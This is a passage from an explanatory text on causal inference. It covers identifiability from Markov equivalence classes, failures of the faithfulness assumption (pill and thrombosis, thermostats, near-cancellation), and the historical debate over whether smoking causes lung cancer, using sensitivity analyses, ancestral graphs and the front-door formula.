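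Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, found a further problem with the larger data set, whose creators had mostly deleted genes they already suspected of regulating others. If gene A regulates gene B, the data are therefore more likely to include the deletion of A than of B. A method that ranks both A → B and B → A highly gets credit for the correct prediction, but the wrong one often can't be checked because the data don't include the deletion of B.

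When Long and Ha scored only pairs in which both genes had a deletion experiment, two recent causal methods lost most of their advantage. One fell behind Lasso, and the other's lead rested on three correct predictions. Long and Ha did not test IDA. The 2010 test also covered only the effects of genes that someone had chosen to delete, so it may have a similar bias. But that bias would have helped Lasso too, so it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between IDA's 33 hits and Lasso's 10.

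The estimated graph is also a weak point. Maathuis and Nandy describe how researchers reran PC on the 63 undisturbed cultures with the genes listed in different orders. The order has no biological meaning, but it affects which independence tests PC performs. Each run found roughly 5,000 lines between genes, but only about 2,000 appeared in almost every run. A modified version, PC-stable, finds the same lines whatever the order, and it mostly kept the lines that had appeared in almost every PC run.

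A small sample can easily lead PC to the wrong graph. With 63 samples and the significance level of 0.01 used in those reruns, the test treats any correlation below about 0.32 as zero. Suppose 63 cultures showed exactly the correlations in the chain X — Z — Y. Because the correlation between X and Y is only 0.3, PC would remove the line between them without conditioning on Z. It would then infer that Z is a collider and draw X → Z ← Y. IDA would report that Z has no effect on Y, without listing 0.5 as another possibility.

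Latent confounders can make the reported set wrong even with unlimited data. Given only X and Y, IDA would draw a plain line and report two possible effects, zero and the full regression coefficient. If X and Y have a hidden common cause, the true effect could be neither. Maathuis and colleagues thought it might be reasonable to assume no latent confounders for their bacterium because they had measured nearly all its genes, but measurements of gene activity leave out much of what is in a cell.

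### When every graph in the class gives the same effect

Given a correct CPDAG, an analyst can tell before running any regression whether the graphs in its class agree on an effect. A path from X to Y is possibly causal if no arrow in the CPDAG points from a later variable on the path to an earlier one. Emilija Perković proved in 2020 that the effect of X on Y is identifiable from the class if and only if no possibly causal path from X to Y starts with a plain line. The condition also applies after background knowledge has turned some plain lines into arrows, provided the analyst has applied Meek's rules.

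In the pavement network, the only possibly causal path from wet to slippery is the arrow wet → slippery, so the effect is identifiable, and P(slippery | do(wet)) = P(slippery | wet) in all three graphs. The effect of the sprinkler on the pavement is not identifiable, because the path sprinkler — season — rain → wet starts with a plain line. In the sprinkler-first graph, the sprinkler acts on the pavement both directly and along that path. In the other two graphs it acts only directly, which is why the graphs gave two different effects, 0.45 and 0.56.

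If someone sets several variables at once, the condition ignores any path from one of them that passes through another. If someone sets both the rain and the sprinkler, the path through the season no longer counts because it passes through rain, leaving only the arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet. In all three graphs, P(wet | do(rain, sprinkler)) = P(wet | rain, sprinkler). The effect of setting both is therefore identifiable, although the effect of setting either one alone is not.

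An undirected edge at X doesn't stop us from identifying the effect of X on Y if no possibly causal path from X to Y starts with that edge. In the CPDAG A — X → Y ← B, A could be a cause or an effect of X. The effect of X on Y is the same either way, because no possibly causal path runs from X through A to Y.

### Listing each possible effect once

IDA would still run two regressions for A — X → Y ← B, one that adjusts for A and one that does not. The two coefficients would be equal with unlimited data, but they differ slightly in a finite sample, and an analyst might mistake them for two possible effects. The same can happen in the chain. If the sample correlation between X and Y were 0.35 instead of 0.3, and PC still found the correct CPDAG, IDA would report effects of Z on Y of 0.50, 0.45 and 0, even though 0.50 and 0.45 estimate the same effect.

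F. Richard Guo and Perković published an algorithm in 2021 that avoids such duplicates. It finds a possibly causal path from X to Y that starts with a plain line, and splits the class in two according to the direction of that line. It then applies Meek's rules to each part and repeats this until the effect is identifiable in every part. Guo and Perković proved that this gives the smallest possible list, because for any two parts, some observational distribution makes the effects different.

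For the effect of Z on Y in the chain, the algorithm splits the class on the line Z — Y. If Z → Y, the effect is 0.5, whichever way the line between X and Z points. If Y → Z, rule 1 forces Z → X and the effect is 0. The algorithm therefore returns two possible effects, each with its own formula. To choose between them, the experimenter only needs to find the direction of the line between Z and Y. Learning the direction between X and Z would help only if it turned out to be X → Z, which would force Z → Y.

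### Allowing for latent variables

Amin Jaber, Jiji Zhang and Elias Bareinboim removed the assumption that every common cause is measured. They considered all the graphs, with or without latent variables, that imply the same independences among the measured variables. A different kind of diagram, introduced in the smoking case, represents this larger class. In 2019 they published an algorithm that takes such a diagram and looks for a formula that gives the effect of X on Y in every member of the class. They proved that the algorithm is complete, meaning that if it finds no formula, no method can identify the effect from the class. In 2022 they extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of a deletion among cells with a given activity of some other gene.

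Some effects remain identifiable in this larger class. If a hidden variable affected both whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery, wet would be a collider between rain and the hidden variable, and conditioning on wet would make rain and slippery dependent. In the daily records, rain and slippery are independent given wet, so under faithfulness there is no such hidden variable, and P(slippery | do(wet)) still equals P(slippery | wet).

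The records do not, however, rule out a hidden common cause of rain and the wet pavement, because adding one to the rain-first graph changes none of the independences among the five measured variables. So even an analyst who knew that the arrows in that graph were right could not determine the effect of rain from the records.

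## Effects that cancel, from contraceptive pills to thermostats

Contraceptive pills can raise a woman's risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein. They also lower that risk by preventing pregnancy, which raises it too. In 1976 Germund Hesslow used this example to argue that a cause need not make its effect more probable. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel, and women who take the pill get thrombosis exactly as often as women who don't. The pavement and yeast analyses relied on faithfulness, an assumption that rules out this kind of cancellation.

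### Two models of the pill

Suppose that pill use, pregnancy and thrombosis follow linear equations with independent normal noise, and that each variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The real variables are closer to yes-or-no, but linear equations keep the arithmetic short. With invented coefficients, the first model is

pregnancy := −0.6 × pill + noise
thrombosis := 0.3 × pill + 0.5 × pregnancy + noise.

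The total effect of the pill on thrombosis is 0.3 + (−0.6 × 0.5) = 0, so the two are uncorrelated. The correlation is −0.6 between the pill and pregnancy, and 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = 0.32 between pregnancy and thrombosis.

In the second model, pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, the pill and thrombosis are independent causes of pregnancy, with coefficients −0.6 and 0.32. This model gives the same three correlations as the first. Because the variables are normal, the correlations fix the whole distribution, so the two models are observationally equivalent. In both, pill users have more thrombosis than other women with the same pregnancy status. This difference comes from the pill's direct effect in the first model and from conditioning on pregnancy, a collider, in the second.

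The models make different predictions about some interventions:

| Intervention | Change in thrombosis, first model | Change in thrombosis, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pregnancy by one unit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raise pill use by one unit | 0 | 0 |
| Raise pill use by one unit, holding pregnancy fixed | 0.3 | 0 |

The last row matters to a woman who cannot become pregnant. A trial that randomised only the pill would not distinguish between the models, because nothing causes pill use in either one, so both predict the same results.

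The faithfulness assumption selects the second model, because its graph implies that the pill and thrombosis are independent. PC, the algorithm used in the yeast study, would remove the line between them and draw a v-structure at pregnancy. That graph is the only member of its equivalence class, so IDA would report zero as the only possible effect of pregnancy on thrombosis and would not list 0.5.

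This graph is implausible because thrombosis does not cause pregnancy. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, point out that faithfulness isn't needed when the order of the variables is known. If the order is pill, pregnancy, thrombosis and there are no latent confounders, regressing thrombosis on the pill and pregnancy gives coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5. The danger is greater with genes or brain regions, where researchers often don't know the order.

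### Why exact cancellation seems unlikely

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a is the effect of the pill on pregnancy, b the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis and c the pill's direct effect on thrombosis, cancellation requires c + ab = 0. In the three-dimensional space of coefficients, this equation describes a surface, which has no volume, so coefficients drawn from any continuous probability distribution have zero chance of landing on it. If the effects cancel when c is 0.3, raising c to 0.31 produces a correlation of 0.01 between the pill and thrombosis.

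Meek proved in 1995 that, without latent confounders, unfaithful distributions have measure zero (zero volume) for linear models with normal noise and for discrete models. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) cites this result but studies violations without competing routes. For example, suppose two switches are each on half the time, independently, and a lamp lights with probability 3/4 when they match and 1/4 when they differ. Each switch on its own is independent of the lamp, although the three variables are jointly dependent. *Unfaithful Probability Distributions in Binary Triple of Causality Directed Acyclic Graph* (Liu, 2025) gives a table of probabilities with this pattern.

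PC tests pairs first, so it would remove all three lines, leaving a graph in which the switches do nothing. That graph would give the correct prediction if someone set one switch and left the other to chance, but not if they set both. This violation also has measure zero. If the second switch were on 60% of the time, the lamp would light with probability 0.55 when the first switch was on and 0.45 when it was off. But people often make things happen with probability exactly one half, for example by tossing a coin.

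### Thermostats and other regulators

The measure-zero argument assumes that nothing adjusts the effects to one another. A thermostat makes such an adjustment by changing the heating to offset the weather. Kennaway (2015) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that such control systems routinely violate faithfulness and are common in machines and living things. Cruise control holds a car's speed steady on hills, and mammals keep their deep body temperature nearly constant. A central bank that steadies output can have a similar effect on economic data, as discussed in a later case.

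In Kennaway's simplest simulation, a controller senses only the gap between a variable and its target. For a room, let T be the temperature relative to the setting on the thermostat, H the contribution of the heating and W the contribution of the weather. Then

T = H + W,
rate of change of H = −kT.

The heating increases while the room is too cold and decreases while it is too warm, and k determines how quickly it responds. Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds of random disturbances that changed about a hundred times more slowly than the controller responded. He found these correlations:

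| Pair | Correlation | Direct causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | 0.002 | yes, in both directions |
| Weather and room temperature | 0.043 | yes |
| Heating and weather | −0.999 | no |

The first correlation is close to zero because T is proportional to the rate of change of H. Over a period of length L, the average of the product of H and its rate of change is (H² at the end − H² at the start) / (2L). If H stays within bounds, this average approaches zero as L grows, and so does the covariance of H and T. The argument works for any positive k, so the zero correlation does not depend on a special choice of parameters.

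The correlation between weather and room temperature is small for a different reason. Since T = H + W and H is uncorrelated with T, this correlation equals the standard deviation of T divided by that of W. In the simulation, the controller reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 23, so the correlation is 1/23, or about 0.043. A better controller would make it smaller.

An analyst who treated the two small correlations as zero would draw a graph that links the heating to the weather and leaves the room temperature unconnected. That graph predicts that switching off the furnace in winter won't make the room colder.

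With perfect measurements, a regression of room temperature on heating and weather would recover the right effects, because the temperature is exactly their sum. But in another simulation, Kennaway assumed that a tenth of the variance in the disturbance went unmeasured. The sum of the heating and the measured disturbance then had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled temperature, because the temperature varied much less than the unmeasured part of the disturbance.

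The thermostat may be an unfair test of PC, which assumes a graph without loops, because heating and temperature affect each other. Kennaway replies that the extensions to feedback systems he reviewed each require a condition that control systems don't meet. His argument is strongest for measurements taken at long intervals. Very frequent measurements could show the heating responding to the temperature, although in his simulations some correlations stayed near zero even when the disturbances were faster than the controller.

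Experiments on regulated systems also need care. A candle placed next to a thermostat makes it turn down the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a sensor that detects candles. An experimenter who wants to set the room temperature must overpower the thermostat or disconnect it. If something that should warm the room barely does, that is a clue to look for another variable that changes to counteract it.

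### Large samples and near-cancellation

Even without regulators, the measure-zero argument has a gap. Exact cancellation has no volume in the space of coefficients, but near-cancellation does, and a finite sample may not distinguish the two. Statisticians describe the problem with two definitions of a reliable method:

- A method is pointwise consistent if, for each model that satisfies the assumptions, its probability of error approaches zero as the sample grows. The sample size it needs may differ from model to model.
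- A method is uniformly consistent if its highest probability of error over all those models approaches zero. One sample size is then large enough for every model.

Pointwise consistency means that lim P(error) = 0 for each model, while uniform consistency means that lim sup P(error) = 0, where sup is the least upper bound over the models. In a test of whether an effect is zero, uniform consistency excludes non-zero effects smaller than some fixed size, since no sample could detect them all.

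A researcher can know how large a sample is enough only if the method is uniformly consistent. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes 2012, first presented in 2003) explains that with pointwise consistency, the bound on the error depends on the effect the researcher is trying to learn. A method may also answer "no conclusion", which never counts as an error. To exclude methods that always give this answer, the definition of a non-trivial method requires a definite answer in at least some cases when the sample is large.

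PC is pointwise consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness, given suitable independence tests. But Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman proved in 2003 that no non-trivial method can be uniformly consistent under those assumptions when the order of the variables is unknown, even without latent confounders. The pill example shows the idea of the proof:

1. Suppose a method correctly reports that pregnancy has no effect on thrombosis when the second model is true, with probability 0.99 at some sample size n.
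2. Return to the first model and change the pill's direct effect from 0.3 to 0.3 + ε. The cancellation is no longer exact, so the model is faithful for small non-zero ε, but pregnancy still has an effect of 0.5.
3. Make ε so small that n records from this model have almost the same probabilities as n records from the second model.
4. The method now reports "no effect" with probability close to 0.99 here too, and it is wrong.

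Increasing n doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises at a smaller ε. For any fixed ε, a large enough sample reveals the difference, so the method can still be pointwise consistent. But its worst-case error stays high unless it draws no conclusion from data like these.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.32, so the correlation between the pill and thrombosis is 0.02. With 10,000 women, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A test at the 5% level detects a correlation only if the sample value is at least 0.0196 in absolute value, so it misses the true correlation in about 48% of samples. In those samples, PC would draw the v-structure and IDA would estimate the effect of pregnancy as zero. With 100,000 women, a correlation of 0.02 is easy to detect, but one of 0.006 is about as hard to detect as 0.02 is with 10,000.

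### Strong faithfulness and how often it fails

One way to restore uniform consistency is to assume that effects never nearly cancel. Zhang and Spirtes call a distribution λ-strong-faithful to a graph if every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. This includes partial correlations, which are the correlations that remain after holding other variables fixed. If λ is 0.05, the assumption excludes any version of the pill model with a direct effect between 0.25 and 0.35. Zhang and Spirtes proved that, for any fixed λ above zero, this assumption makes methods such as PC uniformly consistent for the equivalence class in linear models with normal noise and no latent confounders.

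The assumption is far more restrictive than ordinary faithfulness because it excludes a layer of models around each surface of exact cancellation. Uhler and colleagues calculated how much of the parameter space these layers occupy in linear models with noise variance 1 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A graph of three variables with an arrow between every pair has six such surfaces, three flat and three curved. Larger and denser graphs have many more, because every pair of variables can have a near-zero correlation given many different sets of the others.

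Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds on the share of models that violate strong faithfulness for some simple kinds of graph. With ten variables, their formulas give these minimum shares:

| Graph of ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with arrows leading away from one root | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single ring, ignoring arrow directions | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| One cause acting on one effect through eight separate variables | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

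The tree's bound is 1 − (1 − λ)⁹, which is the chance that at least one of its nine coefficients is smaller than λ. The other graphs have higher bounds because more than one route can connect two variables.

Violations were also common in simulations of random graphs. With ten variables that each had two neighbours on average, the share of violations was nearly 100% at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. The smallest reliably detectable correlation in a sample of size n is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the last two values of λ correspond to samples of very roughly ten thousand and one million.

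PC can miss large effects as well as weak ones, because large effects can cancel, as they do in the pill example. Uhler and colleagues tested how much weak effects contribute to violations by excluding small coefficients. Violations became much rarer in trees, where only one route connects any two variables, so no effects can cancel. Even without weak arrows, a correlation in a tree can be small if the route is long, because the effects along it multiply. In the graph with eight intermediate variables, where effects can cancel, excluding small coefficients made almost no difference.

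These percentages overstate how often PC gives a badly wrong answer. A model counts as a violation if even one correlation is too small, and the mistake may affect only one or two lines. PC also doesn't need every correlation to be large. When Uhler and colleagues checked only the correlations between adjacent variables, given small sets of other variables, the share of violations in random graphs fell slightly. The percentages also depend on the coefficients being uniformly distributed. They would be higher if the coefficients were concentrated near zero and lower if they were near −1 or 1.

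### Nonlinear models and neural networks

Several recent methods use neural networks to learn causal graphs, which lets them handle nonlinear effects, and score whole graphs by how well each fits the data instead of testing one independence at a time. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether near-cancellation is less of a problem for these methods, using artificial data from random nonlinear functions with added noise. Even in sparse graphs of six variables with an average of one neighbour each, only about half the distributions were strong-faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

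Olko and colleagues then built a deliberately slow method for five variables. It trained separate networks for every variable with every possible set of parents, and scored every possible graph, so a poor search could not explain its failures. They ran it on 90 data sets:

| Samples | Data sets with the correct equivalence class |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

The method failed on more than half the data sets even with 8,000 samples. The data sets it solved with 20 samples had an estimated λ of around 0.2, and all those that needed 8,000 had a λ below 0.05. In another test, on ten-variable graphs, four published neural methods also made more errors when λ was lower. The rank correlation between λ and the average number of errors was −0.46.

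These results suggest that scoring whole graphs does not avoid the problem, but the cause of the errors remains partly unclear. Olko and colleagues estimated λ from rank correlations, which can be close to zero even when two variables have a strong nonlinear relationship. A low λ may also result from weak effects without any cancellation. As they acknowledge, randomly generated neural networks may not resemble the systems that scientists study.

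### An assumption about triangles

Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, look for a weaker assumption that still guarantees uniform consistency. Their assumption concerns only triangles, sets of three variables in which every pair is adjacent. Suppose X, Y and Z form a triangle, and e is the coefficient of the arrow between X and Z. For some fixed k above zero, the assumption requires

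|correlation of X and Z given S| ≥ k × |e|

for every set S that leaves the path through Y open at Y. S must therefore exclude Y if Y is part of a chain or fork between X and Z, and include Y if it is a collider. In words, a strong direct effect in a triangle cannot leave only a tiny correlation.

When the pill's two effects cancel exactly, the correlation is 0 and the direct effect is 0.3, so the assumption fails for every k. If the direct effect is 0.32 and the correlation is 0.02, the assumption holds only if k is at most 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. Unlike strong faithfulness, the assumption allows weak arrows, because the correlation it requires shrinks with the direct effect.

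Under this assumption, and some technical conditions, Spirtes and Zhang proved that a modified algorithm gives uniformly consistent estimates of the arrows' coefficients. The algorithm takes a missing line to mean that there is no direct effect only if the result passes a further check. It returns "Unknown" for some coefficients, and for all of them if every pair of variables is adjacent and nothing is known about their order. It also takes longer than PC and needs tests that condition on more variables, which are less likely to detect a real dependence. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is much more likely to hold in practice than strong faithfulness.

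Cancellation outside a triangle can be easier to detect. Suppose the pill's direct effect on thrombosis runs entirely through a blood factor that pregnancy doesn't affect, and researchers measure this factor. The graph then has two routes, pill → pregnancy → thrombosis and pill → factor → thrombosis, and no triangles. If the routes cancel, the pill and thrombosis are independent, both unconditionally and given pregnancy and the factor together. No causal graph is faithful to both independences, because the first would require pregnancy to be a collider between the pill and thrombosis, and the second would require it not to be one.

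Spirtes and Zhang's algorithm would mark that junction as ambiguous. It would still draw arrows from pregnancy and the blood factor to thrombosis, because the two causes are independent given the pill but dependent given both the pill and thrombosis. With enough data, a regression of thrombosis on pregnancy and the factor would then give the correct effect of pregnancy, 0.5. When the factor is unmeasured, the data are faithful to the wrong graph and contain no sign of the cancellation, so only outside knowledge or an experiment that changes pregnancy can reveal the error.

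## Smoking, lung cancer and a hidden common cause

In the early 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared about 1,500 lung cancer patients in British hospitals with a similar number of patients who had other conditions. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy smokers, were more common among the cancer patients. Studies that followed people for several years then found that smokers died of lung cancer about nine or ten times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had developed the theory of randomised experiments, accepted the association but denied that it showed that smoking was the cause. The yeast analysis assumed that every common cause had been measured, and Fisher objected that nobody could assume this about smokers.

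### Fisher's rival models

In letters to the *British Medical Journal* in 1957, reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), Fisher set out two alternatives to smoking causing lung cancer. Early, undiagnosed disease might lead people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might be "both influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958) explains the first alternative by saying that people often light a cigarette to console themselves for a small annoyance, and that a slight chronic inflammation, present for years before the cancer, might have the same effect. Fisher thought the genotype explanation was more likely.

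| Model | Lung cancer if smokers are made to stop | Smoking if doctors cure the early disease |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking → cancer | falls | no change |
| Early disease → smoking | no change | falls |
| Smoking ← genotype → cancer | no change | no change |

Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking. In a German sample of male twins, the twins' smoking habits were distinctly different in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of non-identical pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other, but in a further sample, 23 of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth had similar smoking habits.

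He also pointed out that, among men in Doll and Hill's data who smoked the same number of cigarettes, inhalers were less common among the cancer patients than among the others. If inhalers had got cancer at the same rate as non-inhalers, about 445 of the cancer patients would have been inhalers, but only 399 were. He argued that anyone who inferred causes from associations should conclude that inhaling prevents cancer. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question about inhaling. Either way, the result counted against a simple account of how smoke causes cancer more than it supported a genotype as the common cause.

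Heavy smokers had more lung cancer than light smokers, and people who had quit had less than those who continued. Fisher called these facts "only reiteration of the main association". A genotype that disposes people to smoke might also make them smoke more and find it harder to quit. People who quit of their own accord are therefore not a random sample of smokers, and their lower risk need not result from quitting.

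### Cornfield's inequality

In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) asked how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce the whole association. Statisticians now call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis.

Suppose smoking has no effect on cancer and a genotype affects both. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry it, and carriers get lung cancer γ times as often as other people. If r is the risk without the genotype, the average risk among smokers is r[1 + (γ − 1)p₁], and the same expression with p₀ gives the risk among non-smokers. The observed risk ratio is therefore

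RR = [1 + (γ − 1)p₁] / [1 + (γ − 1)p₀].

Subtracting this from p₁/p₀ gives

p₁/p₀ − RR = (p₁ − p₀) / (p₀[1 + (γ − 1)p₀]),

which is positive. So p₁/p₀ must be larger than RR, and a genotype that explains a ninefold risk must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Since no more than 100% of smokers can carry it, no more than about 11% of non-smokers can.

Prevalences of 99% and 11% have a ratio of exactly nine, but even these are barely enough:

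| Carriers' risk relative to other people's (γ) | Risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers |
|---|---|
| 9 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 |
| no limit | approaches 9 |

With these prevalences, the genotype would explain the full ninefold risk only if non-carriers never got lung cancer. If 5% of non-smokers carried the genotype instead of 11%, carriers would need about 16 times the risk of non-carriers.

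The inequality also applies to the early-disease model if we treat the early disease as a hidden common cause of smoking and later cancer. In a population where half the people smoke, at least 90% of those with the early disease would have to be smokers. That would be a large effect for an inflammation too slight to notice. Many smokers also start in their teens, several decades before any cancer appears.

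Cornfield's calculation assumed a single yes-or-no factor whose effect on cancer is the same for smokers and non-smokers. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed both restrictions. Let a be the largest ratio between smokers and non-smokers in how common any value of the hidden factor is. Let b be the largest ratio between the cancer risks at any two of its values, among people with the same smoking status. Confounding can then explain a risk ratio of at most

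ab / (a + b − 1).

The hidden factor can have any number of values, or combine many separate causes. One American study found a risk ratio of 10.73. If a and b were both 10.73, confounding could explain a ratio of at most 5.63, and smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91. If a and b were equal, each would have to be about 21 to explain the whole association.

None of this refutes the genotype model. A genotype carried by nearly all smokers and very few non-smokers, with a large enough effect on cancer, would fit the data. Rejecting the model requires assuming that no such genotype exists, which the survey data cannot test. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had found or suggested one. Their case was stronger for heavy smokers, whose risk was about 60 times that of non-smokers, according to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*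 (Zwahlen, 2009). A genotype that explained this ratio could occur in at most 1.7% of non-smokers.

Even a large association can sometimes be easy to explain away. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, compare a 1964 study of smoking with a 1976 study of vitamin C in cancer patients. In the 1976 study, patients given vitamin C lived about 160 days longer on average than patients who were not, and the lower end of the confidence interval was about 100 days. Randomised trials later found no benefit. The study had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and a critic found evidence that doctors had classed the treated patients as terminally ill at a much earlier stage. The smoking study matched 36,975 pairs of men on age, occupation, drinking, exercise, past illness and many other factors, and still found a risk ratio of 9.17.

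### Other evidence about smoking

In Doll and Hill's later study of British doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer rose steadily with the amount smoked:

| Smoking | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Light | 47 |
| Moderate | 86 |
| Heavy (over 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 |

The risk was lower among doctors who had stopped smoking, and lowest among those who had stopped at least ten years before. Fisher's reply about dose and quitting still applies, but it requires the genotype to be more common at each higher level of smoking, and less common among people who quit long ago than among those who quit recently.

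Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and genes do not change that fast. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this trend is what led researchers to reject the genotype model in the 1950s. Fisher answered that he had never meant the genotype to explain the trend, only the difference between smokers and non-smokers. He added that smoking had increased more among women, while lung cancer had increased more among men. This comparison is weak if cancer takes decades to develop, because women took up cigarettes later. But Burch (1977) still argued in *The Biology of Cancer* that recorded death rates had risen at about the same time in both sexes, even though women began to smoke some 30 years after men. Better diagnosis could have raised the recorded rates in both sexes at once. The trend shows that something other than genes was involved, but doesn't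 by itself show that it was smoking.

Animal experiments avoided the problem of who chooses to smoke. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on mice produced skin cancers. Critics objected that animal results were inconsistent, and a mouse's skin is a poor substitute for a human lung. In autopsies, Oscar Auerbach and colleagues found precancerous changes in the airways more often in smokers, particularly heavy ones. The autopsies could not rule out a genotype as a common cause, but they showed damage in the tissue that smoke reaches.

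The most direct test of the genotype model came much later, from studying identical twins. They have the same genotype, so if smoking had no effect and genes were the only common cause, a twin who smoked would be no more likely to get lung cancer than one who didn't. Researchers followed pairs in which only one twin had ever smoked and found that the smokers' rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times that of their twins, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.0. This doesn't exclude common causes that twins don't share, such as their jobs.

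### Genes that affect smoking and cancer

Fisher was right that some genes are linked to both smoking and lung cancer. Certain variants in the 15q25.1 region of chromosome 15 affect smoking behaviour and are associated with lung cancer. Harvard School of Public Health's *New research explores role of genetics in smoking and lung cancer* reports that 43% of people have one copy of such a variant and 13% have two. Zhang and Small cite an estimate that, among people who smoke the same amount, having two copies multiplies the odds of lung cancer by 1.7. Because lung cancer is rare, the risk ratio is nearly the same as the odds ratio. Such a gene could therefore produce a risk ratio of at most 1.7 between smokers and non-smokers, even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any.

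Researchers disagree about whether these variants cause cancer directly or only by making people smoke more. One analysis attributed only 2% to 3% of their effect to the number of cigarettes smoked. *Causation, mediation and explanation* argues that errors in recording how much people smoke make the direct effect look too large. Allowing for substantial error raised the share attributed to smoking to between 9% and 13%. *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* (Wang, Broderick and colleagues, 2011) found that each copy of two such variants was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day, and concluded that the variants act through smoking. But *Association study of nicotinic acetylcholine receptor genes* found that a variant in the region was associated with lung cancer among African-Americans who had never smoked, with an odds ratio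 of 1.58.

If Wang and colleagues are right, the variants cause smoking and could raise the risk of cancer only through it, so they are not confounders.

### Ancestral graphs

An analyst who allows for latent variables has many more graphs to consider. There is no limit to how many latent variables a graph can contain, so infinitely many graphs may imply the same independences among the measured variables. Ancestral graphs make the problem finite by leaving the latent variables out and recording their consequences in the edges:

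- A → B means that A causes B, directly or through other variables. The two may also have a latent common cause.
- A ↔ B means that neither causes the other and that a latent variable causes both.

*Towards Characterizing Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* (Ali, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) gives the formal conditions for an ancestral graph. The graph has no directed loops, and if an edge between A and B has an arrowhead at A, then A is not a cause of B, even indirectly. A third kind of edge, a plain line, represents the effects of how the sample was selected. Analysts normally require the graph to be maximal, meaning that for every pair of variables with no edge between them, some set of measured variables separates the two.

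A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, represents an equivalence class of these graphs, much as a CPDAG represents a class of DAGs. Each end of an edge has an arrowhead or a tail if that mark is the same in every member of the class, and a circle if it varies. With data on smoking and cancer alone, the PAG is smoking o—o cancer. If we ignore selection and count early disease as part of the cancer, the class has three members, which correspond to the three models of 1957: smoking → cancer, smoking ← cancer and smoking ↔ cancer.

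The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm returns a PAG. It first removes edges as PC does. It then tests more sets of variables, because with latent causes a variable's neighbours may not be enough to separate it from another variable. Finally, it marks the ends of the remaining edges. Jiji Zhang showed in 2008 that, with some added rules, FCI finds every arrowhead and tail that the independences determine. The method mentioned in the yeast case, which identifies effects from an equivalence class with latent variables, starts from a PAG.

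### A pattern that rules out a hidden cause

Independences among four variables can sometimes exclude a latent common cause of two of them. Suppose researchers record the local cigarette tax, whether a person's army unit gave out free cigarettes, whether the person smokes and whether they get lung cancer. Imagine that the data show just these independences:

- Tax and free cigarettes are independent, but become dependent given smoking.
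- Tax and cancer are dependent, but independent given smoking.
- Free cigarettes and cancer are dependent, but independent given smoking.

Tax and free cigarettes are independent without conditioning on smoking, so smoking must be a collider between them, and both edges have arrowheads at smoking. Tax and cancer are independent given smoking, so smoking cannot be a collider between them. The edge between smoking and cancer therefore has a tail at smoking, which means that smoking causes cancer.

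The same independence rules out a hidden common cause of smoking and cancer, just as the daily records ruled one out for the wet and slippery pavement. FCI would return tax o→ smoking ←o free cigarettes, with smoking → cancer. The circles remain because tax and smoking, for example, might have a common cause.

A different pattern of independences can require a latent common cause, as Ali and colleagues show with four medical variables. Suppose we replace free cigarettes in the smoking example with radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Tax is independent of cancer but becomes dependent on it when we condition on smoking, and radon is independent of smoking but becomes dependent on it when we condition on cancer. The edge between smoking and cancer must then have an arrowhead at both ends, as in Fisher's genotype model.

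Both inferences depend on faithfulness and accurate measurements. If people misreport how much they smoke, tax may still predict cancer within each reported level, which would remove the pattern that would rule out a latent cause.

### The front-door formula

Pearl showed in 1995 that an analyst can sometimes calculate an effect even when the treatment and the outcome have an unmeasured common cause. His front-door formula uses a variable that lies between them. In the usual illustration, x is smoking, z is tar in the lungs and y is cancer, and a hidden genotype affects smoking and cancer. The formula requires three assumptions:

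- Smoking affects cancer only through tar.
- No unmeasured variable affects both smoking and tar.
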